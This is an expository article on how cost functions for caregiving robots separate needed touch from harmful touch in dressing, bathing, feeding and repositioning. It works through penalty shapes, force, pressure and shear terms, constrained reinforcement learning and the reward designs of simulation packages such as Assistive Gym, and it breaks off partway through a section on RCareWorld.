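# Separating needed from harmful contact in the cost functions of assistive and caregiving robots

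## Care tasks in which the robot must touch the person

Assistive and caregiving robots help people with everyday activities they cannot manage alone, or can manage only with difficulty. Some never touch anyone, such as one described in the Los Angeles Times article *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026), which rolls into a New Hampshire couple's living room to prompt a man with dementia to exercise, eat lunch or drink water. But a robot that dresses, washes, feeds or moves a person (the care recipient) has to press on that person's body, so its designers cannot simply train it to keep away. They have to separate needed contact, meaning touch at the place and strength the task requires, from harmful contact, meaning touch that injures, hurts or distresses. They usually do this with a cost, a number that measures unwanted contact and that the robot learns to keep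 low.

Many people need this kind of help. The OECD found that across 31 member countries, an average of 12% of people aged 65 and over received long-term care in 2023. *Long-Term Care Providers and Services Users in the United States*, from the US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), covers about 1.0 million people who lived in assisted living and similar homes in 2025. Of these, 58.6% needed assistance with bathing or showering, 48.4% with dressing, 34.0% with getting in and out of a bed or chair, and 19.5% with eating. NCHS counts supervision and the use of assistive devices as assistance, so these shares overstate how many residents need hands-on help. Among people over 65 in private homes, the need is lower and usually milder. In the Health Survey for England's *Social care for older adults*, which uses data from 2024, 15% had trouble or needed help with a bath or shower, and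 14% with dressing. For most activities, those in need most often said they managed alone with difficulty.

### Dressing

A dressing robot mostly touches the person through the garment, which pushes on the body as the robot pulls it. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019), a software package for simulating robots that assist people, includes a task in which the robot holds a hospital gown and draws one sleeve over the hand, up the forearm and along the upper arm towards the shoulder. The contact moves with the sleeve and builds up wherever the arm bends or widens. It can be brief. In *Wearing A Coat* (2026), a two-armed robot had the first sleeve on after about 15 seconds, with the wearer holding out both arms to help.

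If the robot pulls too weakly or at a poor angle, the sleeve stops at the elbow or slides off. *Bimanual Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) reports frequent failures when a single robot arm tries to put on a tight sleeve. Pulling harder is dangerous because a caught sleeve transmits the extra force to the wearer's arm. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) includes a timed record of such a snag. The robot flagged a possible snag when the force reached about 15 newtons (N). Over the next seven and a half seconds, the force climbed past 35 N, and the robot paused and asked the wearer for help. The wearer freed the cloth, and the force fell to about 1.8 N. Many care recipients cannot reach across and free the cloth themselves.

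### Bathing

Washing a person in bed involves broad, moving and repeated contact. *RABBIT* (Madan, Valdez and colleagues, 2024), a robot built for this task, divides the job into washing with soap, rinsing and drying, so a sponge or towel passes over the same skin several times. Caregivers usually wipe along the limb to apply soap and then pat the skin dry, especially when it is sensitive. Patting presses and lifts, so it drags the skin sideways less than rubbing does.

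A robot that washes a person can cause discomfort or injury if it presses too hard. Pressing too lightly can also do harm, though more slowly, because it leaves the skin dirty. Madan and colleagues point out that leftover soap or water can irritate the skin, raise the risk of inflammation and encourage microbes to grow. Their hardware solution was a washing tool made of springs and soft sponges, which gives way when the robot's estimate of the limb's position is slightly off.

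### Feeding

Feeding involves the smallest contact of the four tasks, in probably the most delicate place. With each bite, a spoon or fork touches the lips, tongue and sometimes the teeth for a second or two. If the utensil stops short or withdraws before the lips close, the food stays on it or falls in the person's lap. If it goes too far, a hard edge presses on the gums or the roof of the mouth. Speed matters as well as force, and Erickson and colleagues penalize a simulated robot when food enters the mouth fast.

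Robots that feed real people tend to change their behaviour during contact. The system in *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) switches to a yielding control mode when it passes a bite to the mouth. It uses measured force to regulate the interaction and triggers an emergency stop if the force exceeds a preset limit.

### Repositioning

Repositioning ranges from lifting an arm back onto an armrest to carrying a person from bed to wheelchair. It involves the largest forces of the four tasks because the robot must support part or all of the person's body. In *Assistive Gym*, the person lies in bed with one arm hanging over the side, and the robot uses a scoop to lift the arm and place it next to the torso. *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a whole-body lift by AIREC, a humanoid from Waseda University and partners. AIREC slid both arms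 under a 15 kg (about 150 N) medical dummy in a care bed, lifted it, turned and set it down in a wheelchair without human help. The dummy's wrists and knees were loosely fastened to make it easier to handle. AIREC's shoulders are not yet strong enough to lift people who weigh about 50 kg (about 490 N) or more.

With too little support, the person slips or the limb drops. Support that is strong enough but badly spread lets a narrow edge dig in or the skin drag across the sheet. Leaving the person alone is also unsafe, because someone who lies in one position for too long can develop pressure sores, wounds that form where body weight squeezes the tissue. *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled* (The Korea Times, 2026) covers a bed that automatically shifts the patient's posture to prevent these sores.

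### Why the factory rule does not carry over

Much of the thinking about safe contact between people and robots comes from industry, including the force limits that designers of care robots often borrow. A factory robot works on objects such as car doors or circuit boards. It touches a worker only when the worker is in its way, and the touch does nothing to further the task. It therefore makes sense for a factory robot to aim for no contact at all, since avoiding contact reduces production only through the time the robot spends slowing down or going around people.

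If a bathing robot's cost function penalizes all contact, its best policy is to keep the sponge off the person's skin, which leaves them unwashed. Contact in care needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, and both depend on the task. Touch can also be good in itself. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) cites research in which physical contact between people had a calming effect and reduced stress, but a robot's touch may not do the same.

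Tests of care robots do not always include the lower limit on contact. *RCareWorld* (2022), a simulator whose tasks were designed with input from occupational therapists, counts a bathing attempt as a success if the sponge reaches the elbow without exceeding a safety force threshold. By that test alone, a sponge that barely grazed the arm would pass. Its feeding task ends at a target near the mouth, before the difficult contact begins. *Assistive Gym* has a stricter washing test, in which the robot must wipe off markers placed 3 cm apart around the arm.

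### How a robot learns a care task

A robot's policy is the rule that turns what it senses into its next movement. In *Assistive Gym*, the robot senses the position of its tool, the force at the tool, its joint angles, and the location of body parts such as the person's wrist, elbow and shoulder. Its next movement is a small change in the angle of each joint.

Engineers could write the robot's policy, its rule for choosing movements, by hand. In reinforcement learning, the robot instead learns a policy by trial and error. It acts and receives a score, called the reward, and a training program adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring movements more likely. Penalties, such as those for spilling food or pressing in the wrong place, are subtracted from the reward.

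With a force penalty, a policy can still score well by pulling too hard if the reward for finishing the task outweighs the penalty. Suppose a designer gives 100 points for a sleeve that reaches the shoulder and takes away 2 points for every newton above 10. A policy that yanks the sleeve on at 30 N loses 40 points and keeps 60, while one that stops at the elbow scores nothing. A constraint is meant to prevent this by setting a limit, say 20 N, that the policy must respect no matter how much reward it would gain by exceeding it. A separate mechanism, the safety stop, halts the robot during use when the force reaches a set level, as the emergency stop on the feeding robot does. It acts only after the force has risen, and it does not by itself teach the robot a better way to pull.

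Early in training a policy moves more or less at random, which is unsafe when the robot is touching a person. Designers therefore do most of the training in simulation, where software computes the motion of the robot and the body and the forces between them. Erickson and colleagues note that a simulator can run thousands of trials in a few hours without putting anyone at risk, and in theirs the simulated person can have a tremor, weak joints or a limited range of movement. The drawback is that contact behaves differently in the simulator than on a real person, a difference called the simulation-to-reality gap. AIREC learned its lift in simulation and then replayed the movement on the physical robot without correcting it. That can work with a dummy, but a person who stiffens or reaches for the bed rail may not be in the position the simulation predicted.

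### Force, pressure and shear

Force is the total push, in newtons. A 1 kg bag of sugar resting on an open hand pushes down with about 10 N.

Pressure is force divided by the area it acts on, measured in kilopascals (kPa) or newtons per square centimetre. A bag of sugar weighing 10 N exerts a pressure of 1 kPa when its weight is spread over 100 cm² of palm. If the sugar hangs from one finger in a carrier bag, the thin handle hurts because the same weight presses on only 1 cm², raising the pressure to 100 kPa.

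Shear is force that drags the skin sideways. Someone sliding down in a propped-up bed feels it when the skin on their back sticks to the sheet while the rest of the body keeps moving. A sensor that measures only how hard something presses straight down will not detect it.

### What one force reading leaves out

A robot arm often has a force sensor at or near its hand, but the same reading can occur during good care or while the robot is injuring someone. The dressing system described above stops and asks for help at 35 N. That is also roughly the weight of an adult's arm, so a robot that lifts an arm back onto a bed may routinely have to push about that hard and would need a different threshold.

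Whether contact is harmful depends partly on its area. Erickson and colleagues penalized high pressure separately from high force because a robot must sometimes apply large forces over a large surface, as when it moves a person's arm. Location also matters, but a sensor at the robot's hand does not directly measure it. When a sleeve catches, the robot registers a pull at its gripper, while the cloth may be tightening around an elbow or thumb some distance away. The target zone is designers' term for the part of the body that the task requires the robot to touch, and a cost that treats contact inside and outside it differently needs some way to locate the contact. Direction matters because a pull along the arm brings the sleeve up, while the same pull across it mainly drags skin. Duration matters because a load that is harmless for the few seconds of a wipe can damage tissue if it stays in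 one spot for hours.

How much force is acceptable also depends on the person. *PrioriTouch* (2025) asked 98 people how comfortable they would be with a robot touching each of 37 regions of the body. It used their answers to scale published pain limits, which gave the force its simulated care recipients would accept on each body part. Of the residents in the NCHS survey, 19.1% had osteoporosis, which weakens bone, and 36.7% had Alzheimer's disease or another dementia, which can make it hard to say that something hurts. People also move during care. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) had people make large arm movements while a robot dressed them, as a stand-in for tremor, spasticity (involuntary tightening of the muscles) and shifts of posture. A sudden rise in force during such a movement might mean that the garment has snagged, or only that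 the person moved.

Evidence on whether designers can write cost functions that handle all this comes from very different kinds of study. Simulations can compare cost functions over thousands of trials, but only on simulated skin and cloth. Trials with people involve real bodies, but usually only a few, and often healthy ones. Sensing experiments test whether a robot can measure the inputs a cost function needs. The industrial limits are based on pain measurements in healthy adults, and clinical records show how frail or impaired bodies differ. Measurements of human caregivers indicate how much force good care takes. Surveys record what care recipients say they would accept, which may differ from what they accept when a robot touches them.

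## How a cost can allow needed contact and penalise excess

In this example, a robot washes a forearm with a damp sponge. It chooses a small movement ten times a second, and each choice is one step. At every step the sponge presses on the skin with some force f, which the designer has to turn into points. The numbers below are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not safe limits for skin.

### Why a penalty on all force ends the washing

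Suppose the sponge cleans better the harder it presses, up to a force f₀, and that pressing harder than f₀ removes no more soap. The task reward per step is a·min(f/f₀, 1), which climbs in a straight line from zero to a and then stays flat. The designer subtracts a penalty of λ points for every newton:

score(f) = a·min(f/f₀, 1) − λf

Below f₀, each extra newton adds a/f₀ points and subtracts λ points, so the score is (a/f₀ − λ)·f. Above f₀, the reward stops growing but the penalty does not, so pressing harder cannot help. If λ is smaller than a/f₀, the best force is therefore f₀. If λ is larger, any contact lowers the score, and the best policy is to hold the sponge in the air.

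With a = 10 points and f₀ = 5 N, the critical value of λ is 2 points per newton. At λ = 1.5, pressing with 5 N scores 10 − 7.5 = 2.5. At λ = 2.5, pressing with 5 N scores −2.5, pressing with 2 N scores −1, and hovering scores 0. Hovering is then the highest-scoring behaviour, so a better training program will not make the robot press.

The reward does not have to be linear in force. For any reward r(f), no touch can score above zero once λ exceeds the largest value of r(f)/f, which is the most reward per newton that contact can give. This maximum can vary along the arm. If a dried patch needs 8 N instead of 5 N, the critical value of λ there is 10/8 = 1.25, so a robot trained with λ = 1.5 washes the skin that needs only 5 N and skips the patch.

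A fixed weight is also a poor way to reach a force in between. Suppose this person's skin tolerates only 3 N. Any λ below 2 leads to 5 N, any λ above 2 leads to no contact, and at exactly 2 every force from 0 to 5 N has the same total cost. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a stronger result for a small problem in which the task is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x under a limit. Every weight below 1 gives a solution that violates the limit, every weight above 1 gives one that sacrifices the task completely, and no weight gives the right answer.

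### Different charges inside and outside the target zone

The obvious repair is to stop charging for contact where the task requires it. The designer splits the force into a part inside the target zone, here the forearm, and a part outside it, and charges only for the second:

penalty = λ_out·f_out

With λ_out = 5, a robot that leans on the person's ribs with 4 N loses 20 points, but it loses none for the sponge's contact with the forearm. Erickson and colleagues similarly split the penalties in their simulation, with one term for force away from the target and another for high force near it.

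With this change the robot washes again, but the forearm is not protected from excessive force, because 5 N and 50 N there both score 10 points. If the robot's estimate of the elbow's position is 2 cm off, a strip of skin that needs washing also falls outside the zone. There λ_out is above the critical value of 2, so the policy leaves the strip dirty. Raising the penalty gradually over a few centimetres reduces this problem. Some needed contact, such as steadying the wrist with a second hand, lies outside any zone drawn around the dirt.

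### A charge that starts at a threshold

To protect the forearm itself, the designer can leave moderate force free and charge for the excess over a threshold F:

penalty = β·max(0, f − F)

With F = 8 N and β = 3, the sponge can press with 5 N without penalty, while pressing with 12 N incurs a penalty of 12 points. This shape also works for the skin that tolerates 3 N. With F = 3 N and any β above 2, the score rises up to 3 N and falls beyond it, so the best force is exactly 3 N. Ramirez and colleagues criticise fixed weights on the whole quantity, but they exempt penalties like this one, which apply only to the amount by which the quantity breaks a limit.

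*FORGE* (Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues, 2024) used this formula to train a robot arm for assembly work. In real trials with an 8 mm peg, the arm succeeded 84% of the time with a mean force of 5.5 N. A version trained without the penalty, at the lower of two controller stiffness settings, succeeded 64% of the time with a mean force of 6.9 N. But the highest force was no lower with the penalty (12.8 N against 11.9 N). The penalty seems to have made ordinary contact gentler without reducing the peak forces, which may matter more when a robot touches a person.

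Their work also shows that a threshold set too low can prevent a robot from completing its task. A snap-fit connector needed 15 N, so a policy limited to less force could not close it. They therefore started at 7.5 N and raised the threshold after each failure until the part clicked in. If a robot washing a forearm used this procedure, it would find the force needed to clean the skin, but the skin might not be able to bear that force.

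The shape of the penalty matters. This table gives the points lost in one step under four versions of it, all with a threshold of 8 N.

| Force | Excess only: 3(f − 8) | Whole force: 3f | Squared excess: (f − 8)² | Excess only, capped at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 N | 3 | 27 | 1 | 3 |
| 15 N | 21 | 45 | 49 | 20 |
| 50 N | 126 | 150 | 1,764 | 20 |

Penalising the whole force once it passes the threshold, rather than only the excess, makes the penalty jump from zero at 7.9 N to about 24 points at 8.1 N. robosuite, a software library for simulating robot arms, appears to do this in its table-wiping task, where the penalty scales with the wiper's force once that force passes a maximum. If the force varies by half a newton from step to step, the policy can avoid the jump only by staying well below the threshold. This is harmless when washing needs 5 N, but when it needs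 7.5 N, the robot will probably press too lightly.

The cap is worse, because it penalises extreme force no more than moderate force. Designers use it because a simulator can produce a huge momentary force when two bodies overlap, and one such spike can overwhelm everything else the policy has learned. But under the capped penalty, a robot already pressing with 15 N incurs no further penalty by going to 50 N and gains nothing by easing back to 15 N. Ending the trial at the first violation with a fixed penalty has a similar fault, since the penalty does not depend on how hard the last push was. A penalty that grows more slowly at high forces, for instance with the logarithm of the excess, would limit the effect of spikes and still penalise 50 N more than 15 N.

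Squaring the excess force penalises large violations more heavily relative to small ones. Without squaring, ten steps at 1 N over the threshold receive the same total penalty as one step at 10 N over. With squaring, the single hard push receives ten times the penalty of the ten smaller violations combined. This suits preventing sudden injury, but it gives long periods slightly over the threshold a very small penalty.

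### A reward for staying in a band

None of these penalties encourages the robot to press hard enough. The cleaning reward does, if the simulator distinguishes clean skin from dirty skin. If it doesn't, a designer can reward force within a band, for example by giving one point for every step in which the force is between 4 and 6 N. *Learning a High-quality Robotic Wiping Policy Using Systematic Reward Analysis* (Liu, Kang and Ha, 2025) uses a smooth version of this reward for a simulated arm that wipes tabletops. The reward follows a bell curve, exp(−(f − μ)²/2σ²), which peaks when the force f equals the target μ, set to 60 N in the paper.

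The bell curve has the same weakness as the cap. With a target of 5 N and a width σ of 2 N, the reward is 1 at 5 N and 0.14 at 9 N, but it is practically zero at both 15 N and 50 N, so excess force needs a separate penalty. Nguyen, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, combine a target force with a penalty for excess in another way. Their policy loses 0.02 points for each newton by which the force misses the target, in either direction, and another 0.02 for each newton over a threshold. They keep the target at least 1 N below the threshold so that small tracking errors do not count as violations. When their robot squeezed a box between its palms in simulation, the force stayed at or below the 2 N threshold however far inside the box the command placed the hands. The physical robot also lifted the box each time, but it had no force sensors to confirm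 that the force stayed within the threshold.

A band reward's second fault comes from giving a point for every step of contact at the right force. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later points, for instance by 1% per step. A robot that wipes at the right force forever then collects 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100 points, so it does better by never finishing unless the bonus for finishing exceeds 100 points. A very large bonus can make the robot rush, because each step of delay reduces the bonus's discounted value. Suppose a careful wash takes 20 seconds, while a careless one takes 5 seconds and earns nothing for force. At 10 steps per second, the careless wash scores higher once the bonus exceeds about 184 points.

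Liu and colleagues made this calculation for their own robot and judged the original reward unworkable. It led to poor policies in four of five training runs, and in half the cases the robot wiped without end, which wastes time on a table and would also rub the skin raw on a forearm. They then gave the force reward only once for each region the wiper crossed on its way to the next point. The success rate rose from 58% to 92%, but force accuracy got somewhat worse and recovered only when a language model adjusted the weights during training.

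### Pressure and shear

The charges so far depend on total force, which is the same 10 N whether it rests on 100 cm² of sponge (1 kPa) or, after a slip, on 1 cm² of the sponge's plastic holder (100 kPa). Both cases pass an 8 N threshold by the same 2 N and lose the same 6 points. A pressure term separates them:

penalty = κ·max(0, p − P), where p = f/A

Here A is the contact area and P is a pressure threshold. With P = 20 kPa and κ = 0.5, the penalty is zero for the flat sponge and 40 points for the plastic edge.

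An average over the whole contact can still hide high pressure at an edge. Suppose 8 of the 10 N pass through a hard seam of 1 cm² and the remaining 2 N spread over the other 99 cm². The average is still 1 kPa, but the pressure under the seam is 80 kPa. The term therefore has to use the highest local pressure, which requires a sensor or simulator that resolves small patches of skin. Pressure also cannot replace force. A broad pad of 200 cm² at 15 kPa stays under the threshold but pushes with 300 N, enough to force a shoulder out of position.

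Shear, the sideways force on the skin, needs its own term because a sponge can drag skin hard without pressing hard. The designer has to write this term as carefully as the first penalty, because wiping always produces some shear. If the term penalised all shear, the robot would learn to press straight down or avoid contact altogether.

### Load that builds up over time

The terms above look at one step at a time, and some harm comes from many acceptable steps in a row. To capture it, the designer can keep a running total for each patch of skin:

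D = Σ p·Δt

The sum adds up the pressure at each step multiplied by the step's duration. A stroke at 4 kPa that spends 3 seconds on a patch adds 12 kPa·s, so a budget of 60 kPa·s allows five such strokes on that patch.

The robot has to total the load on each patch of skin separately. If it totals load over the whole arm, it can't distinguish twenty strokes spread along the arm from twenty on the wrist bone. A plain sum also treats 100 kPa for one second the same as 1 kPa for 100 seconds, which is unlikely to match how skin responds, and it ignores recovery between washes. Designers can account for recovery by gradually reducing a patch's total while it is free of load, but the right rate and the limits themselves are clinical questions.

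To stay within such a budget, a policy needs the remaining amount as an input, alongside the joint angles and forces. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that a budget for a whole trial is equivalent to a limit at each step that shrinks as the robot uses up the budget. After four strokes the patch has 12 kPa·s left, so any stroke that would add more than that breaks the limit. The discount that makes later points worth less should not apply here, because at 1% per step, load in the 200th step would count for only 13% of its real size.

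### Constraints and the Lagrangian method

Every term above is a penalty, so a large enough reward can outweigh it, as when the robot pulls the sleeve on with 30 N of force. In theory, a constraint prevents that trade-off.

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the states the robot can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward, a cost, and a budget d for the cost. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, which is why the remaining load budget has to be part of the state. The robot adds up reward and cost separately over a whole trial, here one wash. If R is the total reward and C the total cost, the problem is:

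maximise the average of R, subject to: average of C ≤ d

If the cost at each step is the force above 8 N, and the budget d for the total cost is 10, a robot uses up the budget by pressing with 9 N for ten steps or with 18 N for one step.

Many training programs solve this with the Lagrangian method, which turns the constraint back into a penalty but lets the program set the weight. It works on the expression L = average R − λ·(average C − d) and repeats four steps:

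1. Start with λ = 0, so that only the washing counts.
2. Run a batch of simulated washes and measure the average cost.
3. Add to λ a small multiple of the overshoot, average C − d, but never let λ fall below zero.
4. Adjust the policy to raise the average of R − λC, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the first batch has an average cost of 30 and the multiple is 0.05. The overshoot is 20, so λ rises to 1. The policy becomes gentler and the next batch averages 18, raising λ to 1.4. The batch after that averages 8, which is below the budget, so λ falls to 1.3. If all goes well, λ settles where the average cost equals the budget. A fixed penalty is the special case in which the multiple in step 3 is zero.

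Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed weights with the Lagrangian method on a classification task that required an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights across six orders of magnitude and none hit the target, though they acknowledge that a finer search might have found one that did. With the same 20 values as the multiple in step 3, the Lagrangian method hit the target 15 times and took about 5% more computing time. The task didn't involve a robot, and training a robot by trial and error is noisier, so the advantage may be smaller there.

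The method can fail to settle. Suppose the designer makes all force the cost and sets the limit at 3 N. While λ is below the never-touch threshold of 2, the policy moves towards 5 N, which exceeds the limit and pushes λ up. Once λ passes 2, the policy moves towards no contact, λ falls, and the cycle repeats. Ramirez and colleagues report that the plain method also failed to settle when applied to their cosine problem and needed an extra damping rule.

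Setting a cost limit does not guarantee that a robot will stay within it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested five standard methods on simulated robots that had to reach a goal without entering hazards, with a cost budget of 25. On the simplest task, the three methods that performed well had average costs of 47 to 52, about twice the budget.

### What a limit on average cost permits

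A policy can meet the limit on average cost and still be dangerous. If the limit is 10, a robot can wash 99 arms without any excess force and press on the hundredth with 100 N too much for a full second. That last wash has a cost of 100 × 10 steps = 1,000, so the average over all hundred is 10, which is within the limit. *BCPPO* (2026) gives the general case: a policy with zero cost in 95% of trials and cost L in the rest meets the limit whenever 0.05·L does not exceed it. The Lagrangian method cannot correct this because it adjusts λ using only the average cost.

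The bad 5% of washes may also be concentrated among certain people. If a few of the simulated people have a stiff, bent elbow, the policy may hurt them every time while handling everyone else gently.

One response is to limit the cost at every step, so that f ≤ 20 N, say, must hold throughout the wash. Gentle washes then can't offset a violent one. The limit can also change as the sponge moves from muscle to the thin skin over the wrist bone. One version that Wachi and colleagues list limits only the expected cost at each step, which again averages over washes. The strict version requires the limit to hold with probability 1. If the person may jerk an arm into the sponge, the robot can guarantee this only if it has a reliable bound on how the arm can move.

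Surveys differ on how hard per-step limits are to handle. Wachi and colleagues consider them easier than limits on a total. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call them necessary for robot manipulation but among the most challenging constraints in the field. Both can be right, because a per-step limit is easy to write and check but hard to guarantee when the robot cannot predict exactly what its next movement will do.

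Another response is to limit how often the force is too high. If the cost counts the steps above 20 N, the chance that a wash contains at least one such step cannot exceed the average count per wash. Keeping that average at or below 0.001 therefore keeps the chance at or below one in a thousand. This does not limit the severity of a violation, since 21 N and 200 N both count as one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, a designer also needs about 3,000 washes in a row without a violation, which is easy in simulation but impractical in most trials with people.

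Limits on the worst cases take severity into account. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share of trials, often the worst 10%. In the example with one violent wash in a hundred, the ten worst washes cost 100 on average, ten times the budget, so the policy fails. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes CVaR as a way to limit rare but severe side effects in medical treatment. But CVaR is still an average. If the violent wash happens once in a thousand, the worst 10% is that wash and 99 harmless ones, which cost 10 on average, so the policy passes. *SteinGate* (2026) describes another option, a penalty that rises steeply as the total cost of a trial approaches dangerous levels.

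Tetteh and Fleming found that limits on the worst cases can be very hard to meet. Across their three navigation tasks, the worst 10% of trials had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. One method had an average cost of 19, under the budget of 25, but a worst-case average of 139. When they tightened the constraints in four different ways, the robots almost stopped reaching their goals, and the worst trials stayed far over budget. This is worse than a robot that holds the sponge in the air, which fails at its task but hurts nobody. On tasks where a simulated body had to run without exceeding a speed limit, however, several methods kept the worst cases within budget and still ran well.

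They suggest that the difference depends on how often a policy can produce trials that are both safe and successful. If the same is true of washing, worst-case limits should work when the force needed to clean is well below the force that harms, and fail when the two overlap, as they may on very fragile skin. Nobody has shown that it is, since these tasks involve no contact with a body.

### Choosing between penalties and constraints

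A penalty sets how much harm is acceptable for a given amount of progress. If a step of good washing earns 10 points and each newton of excess force loses 3, one good step offsets a little over 3 N of excess, even if nobody chose that trade-off deliberately. Changing the reward also changes the trade-off, even if the penalty weight stays the same. Ramirez and colleagues argue that this affects accountability, because a nurse or regulator can see and dispute a decision to raise a force limit from 8 to 12 N, while lowering the penalty weight β from 3 to 2 looks like routine tuning.

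A constraint needs a defensible limit, which many kinds of contact don't have. Discomfort grows gradually, but a hard limit of 8 N allows 7.9 N and forbids 8.1 N. A penalty represents such contact more accurately. Ramirez and colleagues accept this and recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. They also concede that a model can meet a constraint in training and break it in use, though a penalty gives no better protection against that.

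Constraints can also leave the robot without a permitted action. If the limit is 3 N and soap comes off only at 4 N, a policy that obeys the limit never cleans the arm. In the Lagrangian method, a λ that keeps growing is a useful warning sign of this. The robot can also run out of permitted actions in the middle of a wash. Suppose the person bends the elbow and traps the sponge at 25 N, above the 20 N limit, and the force will stay above the limit for a moment whether the robot stays still or pulls out. The designer has to decide in advance what the robot does then. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, have their dressing robot take the action with the lowest predicted force. This seems sensible, but it may prolong the squeeze if the gentlest next movement is not the quickest way out.

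For the forearm, combining a penalty with a constraint looks better than using either alone. The penalty discourages excess force and pressure for comfort, the per-step constraint guards against injury, and a safety stop works independently of the policy. This combination still trades force against care, but the designer can inspect the rate. Once the Lagrangian method has settled, λ is roughly the number of points the robot would gain if the budget rose by one unit. If λ is 1.3 and a step of good washing earns 10 points, allowing about 8 N more excess force for one step would make one more step of washing possible. If λ is much higher than that, the budget is preventing a lot of care, and the designer should check whether it is too strict or the robot is using the wrong tool.

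## Simulation experiments with contact costs

Designers can test a cost function on simulated people before a robot touches anyone, and see what behaviour it produces. Enough has been published about the rewards in three software packages for training care robots to work out what each one encourages. The same stroke of a sponge can carry no penalty in one package, a large penalty in another and a reward in the third.

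### A cost with seven terms

*Assistive Gym*, from 2019, is the oldest of the three. Its robot acts ten times a second, and at each step it receives a reward for progress with the task, minus a preference cost for things the care recipient would dislike. Erickson and colleagues built this cost from seven terms, which they switch on or off to suit the task without changing their weights.

| What the term measures | Weight |
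|---|---|
| Speed of the robot's hand | 0.25 |
| Force away from the target | 0.01 |
| Force above 10 N near the target | 0.05 |
| Food or water spilled on the person | 1.0 |
| Food or water entering the mouth fast | 1.0 |
| Force of a garment on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

Suppose the robot is wiping a forearm. Pressing on the forearm with 8 N adds no cost, because the force is on the target and below 10 N. Pressing on the ribs with 8 N adds 0.01 × 8 = 0.08 points per step, or 16 points if it lasts the whole 20-second trial. The cost function therefore separates contact by place and allows the contact that washing needs.

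However, the penalty for contact in the wrong place is small. A one-armed robot loses the same 0.08 points by moving its hand at 16 cm per second, partly because the formula counts a single hand's speed twice. Shoving a person's ribs with 50 N for one second loses the robot 5 points. The best robot averaged 109 points per trial at bathing a person who held still, so a policy could shove the person once in every trial and keep most of its score.

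Erickson and colleagues describe the term for high force near the target in words and give its equation only in their code. If the term penalizes only the force above 10 N, pressing with 12 N adds a penalty of 0.10 points per step. If it penalizes the whole force once that exceeds 10 N, the same push adds 0.60 points. The released code appears to use the second version, so the penalty jumps by half a point at the threshold, as in robosuite's table-wiping task.

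Fixed weights also have a larger effect in some tasks than in others. A sleeve that presses on the arm with 10 N throughout a trial incurs a 20-point penalty. That would hardly matter in scratching, where the best robot averaged 281 points. In dressing, the best average was 11.5 points, so the garment penalty alone could exceed the robot's usual score. The garment term has no threshold either, so it penalizes even the contact needed to put the sleeve on.

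The cost function has no term for harm from shear, prolonged load on one patch of skin, or strain on a joint. The software uses a neural network trained on recordings of human movement to detect impossible arm poses, and returns the simulated arm to its previous pose when it finds one. This check doesn't penalize joint strain in poses that are still possible, although a robot that twists a real shoulder towards its limit causes pain before the pose becomes impossible.

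### What the robots learned

Erickson and colleagues trained four robot models on six tasks. They trained each policy for about 50,000 trials and kept the best of three training runs. In one set of experiments, the simulated person tried to hold still. In another, the person could move the arm or head, with just enough strength to lift it against gravity, and learned to help as the robot trained. The table shows how often the highest-scoring robot succeeded in 100 test trials.

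| Task | Person holds still | Person helps |
|---|---|---|
| Scratching an itch | 54% | 68% |
| Bathing in bed | 24% | 81% |
| Feeding | 88% | 99% |
| Giving a drink | 72% | 79% |
| Dressing | 26% | 89% |
| Lifting an arm onto the bed | 8% | not tested |

The most instructive failure was in arm lifting. The robot had a scoop that could have spread the arm's weight over a broad surface, but the policies often lifted with its thin edge, which put high pressure on the arm. The four robots' average scores ranged from −162 to −228. The pressure term penalized this fault heavily, but training still did not find a better lift. Sliding the flat of a scoop under a limp arm takes a series of precise movements, and a robot that starts with random movements may rarely find them by chance. A higher weight on pressure would probably not have helped, because it would have penalized the bad lift more without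 making the good one easier to find.

Help from the person raised success by an average of 30.4 percentage points across the other five tasks, including 63 points in dressing and 57 in bathing. In scratching, the simulated person learned to turn the arm so that the robot could reach the underside. By moving, a care recipient can reduce the awkward contact that a task needs. A cost function that treats all of the person's movements as disturbances would not account for this benefit.

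But the simulated person was an ideal partner who had practised with the robot. The two shared one reward, so the person also gained points whenever the robot kept its forces low. Real care recipients have not practised thousands of times with their robot, and some cannot move the arm at all. Erickson and colleagues left arm lifting out of this experiment because a person as strong as the simulated one could often put the arm back on the bed unaided.

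It is also unclear how much the contact costs reduced harmful contact. Erickson and colleagues report scores and success rates but not the forces on the person, and they did not train comparison policies without the costs. They also limited the robot's motor strength to make high forces less likely, so any gentleness in the trained robots may be partly due to that limit.

### Softer bodies and a caregiving contest

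*RCareWorld* models the body in more detail and offers two ways to build a simulated care recipient. One moves the skeleton with simulated muscles. The other moves the joints directly and surrounds the bones with soft tissue that dents when a robot presses on it. The simulated people are based on clinical data from six care recipients, whose conditions include stroke, spinal cord injury and cerebral palsy. The data cover body size, weight, muscle strength and how far each joint moves when the person or a caregiver moves it. They do not cover how much pressure the person's skin tolerates or when pressure starts to hurt.

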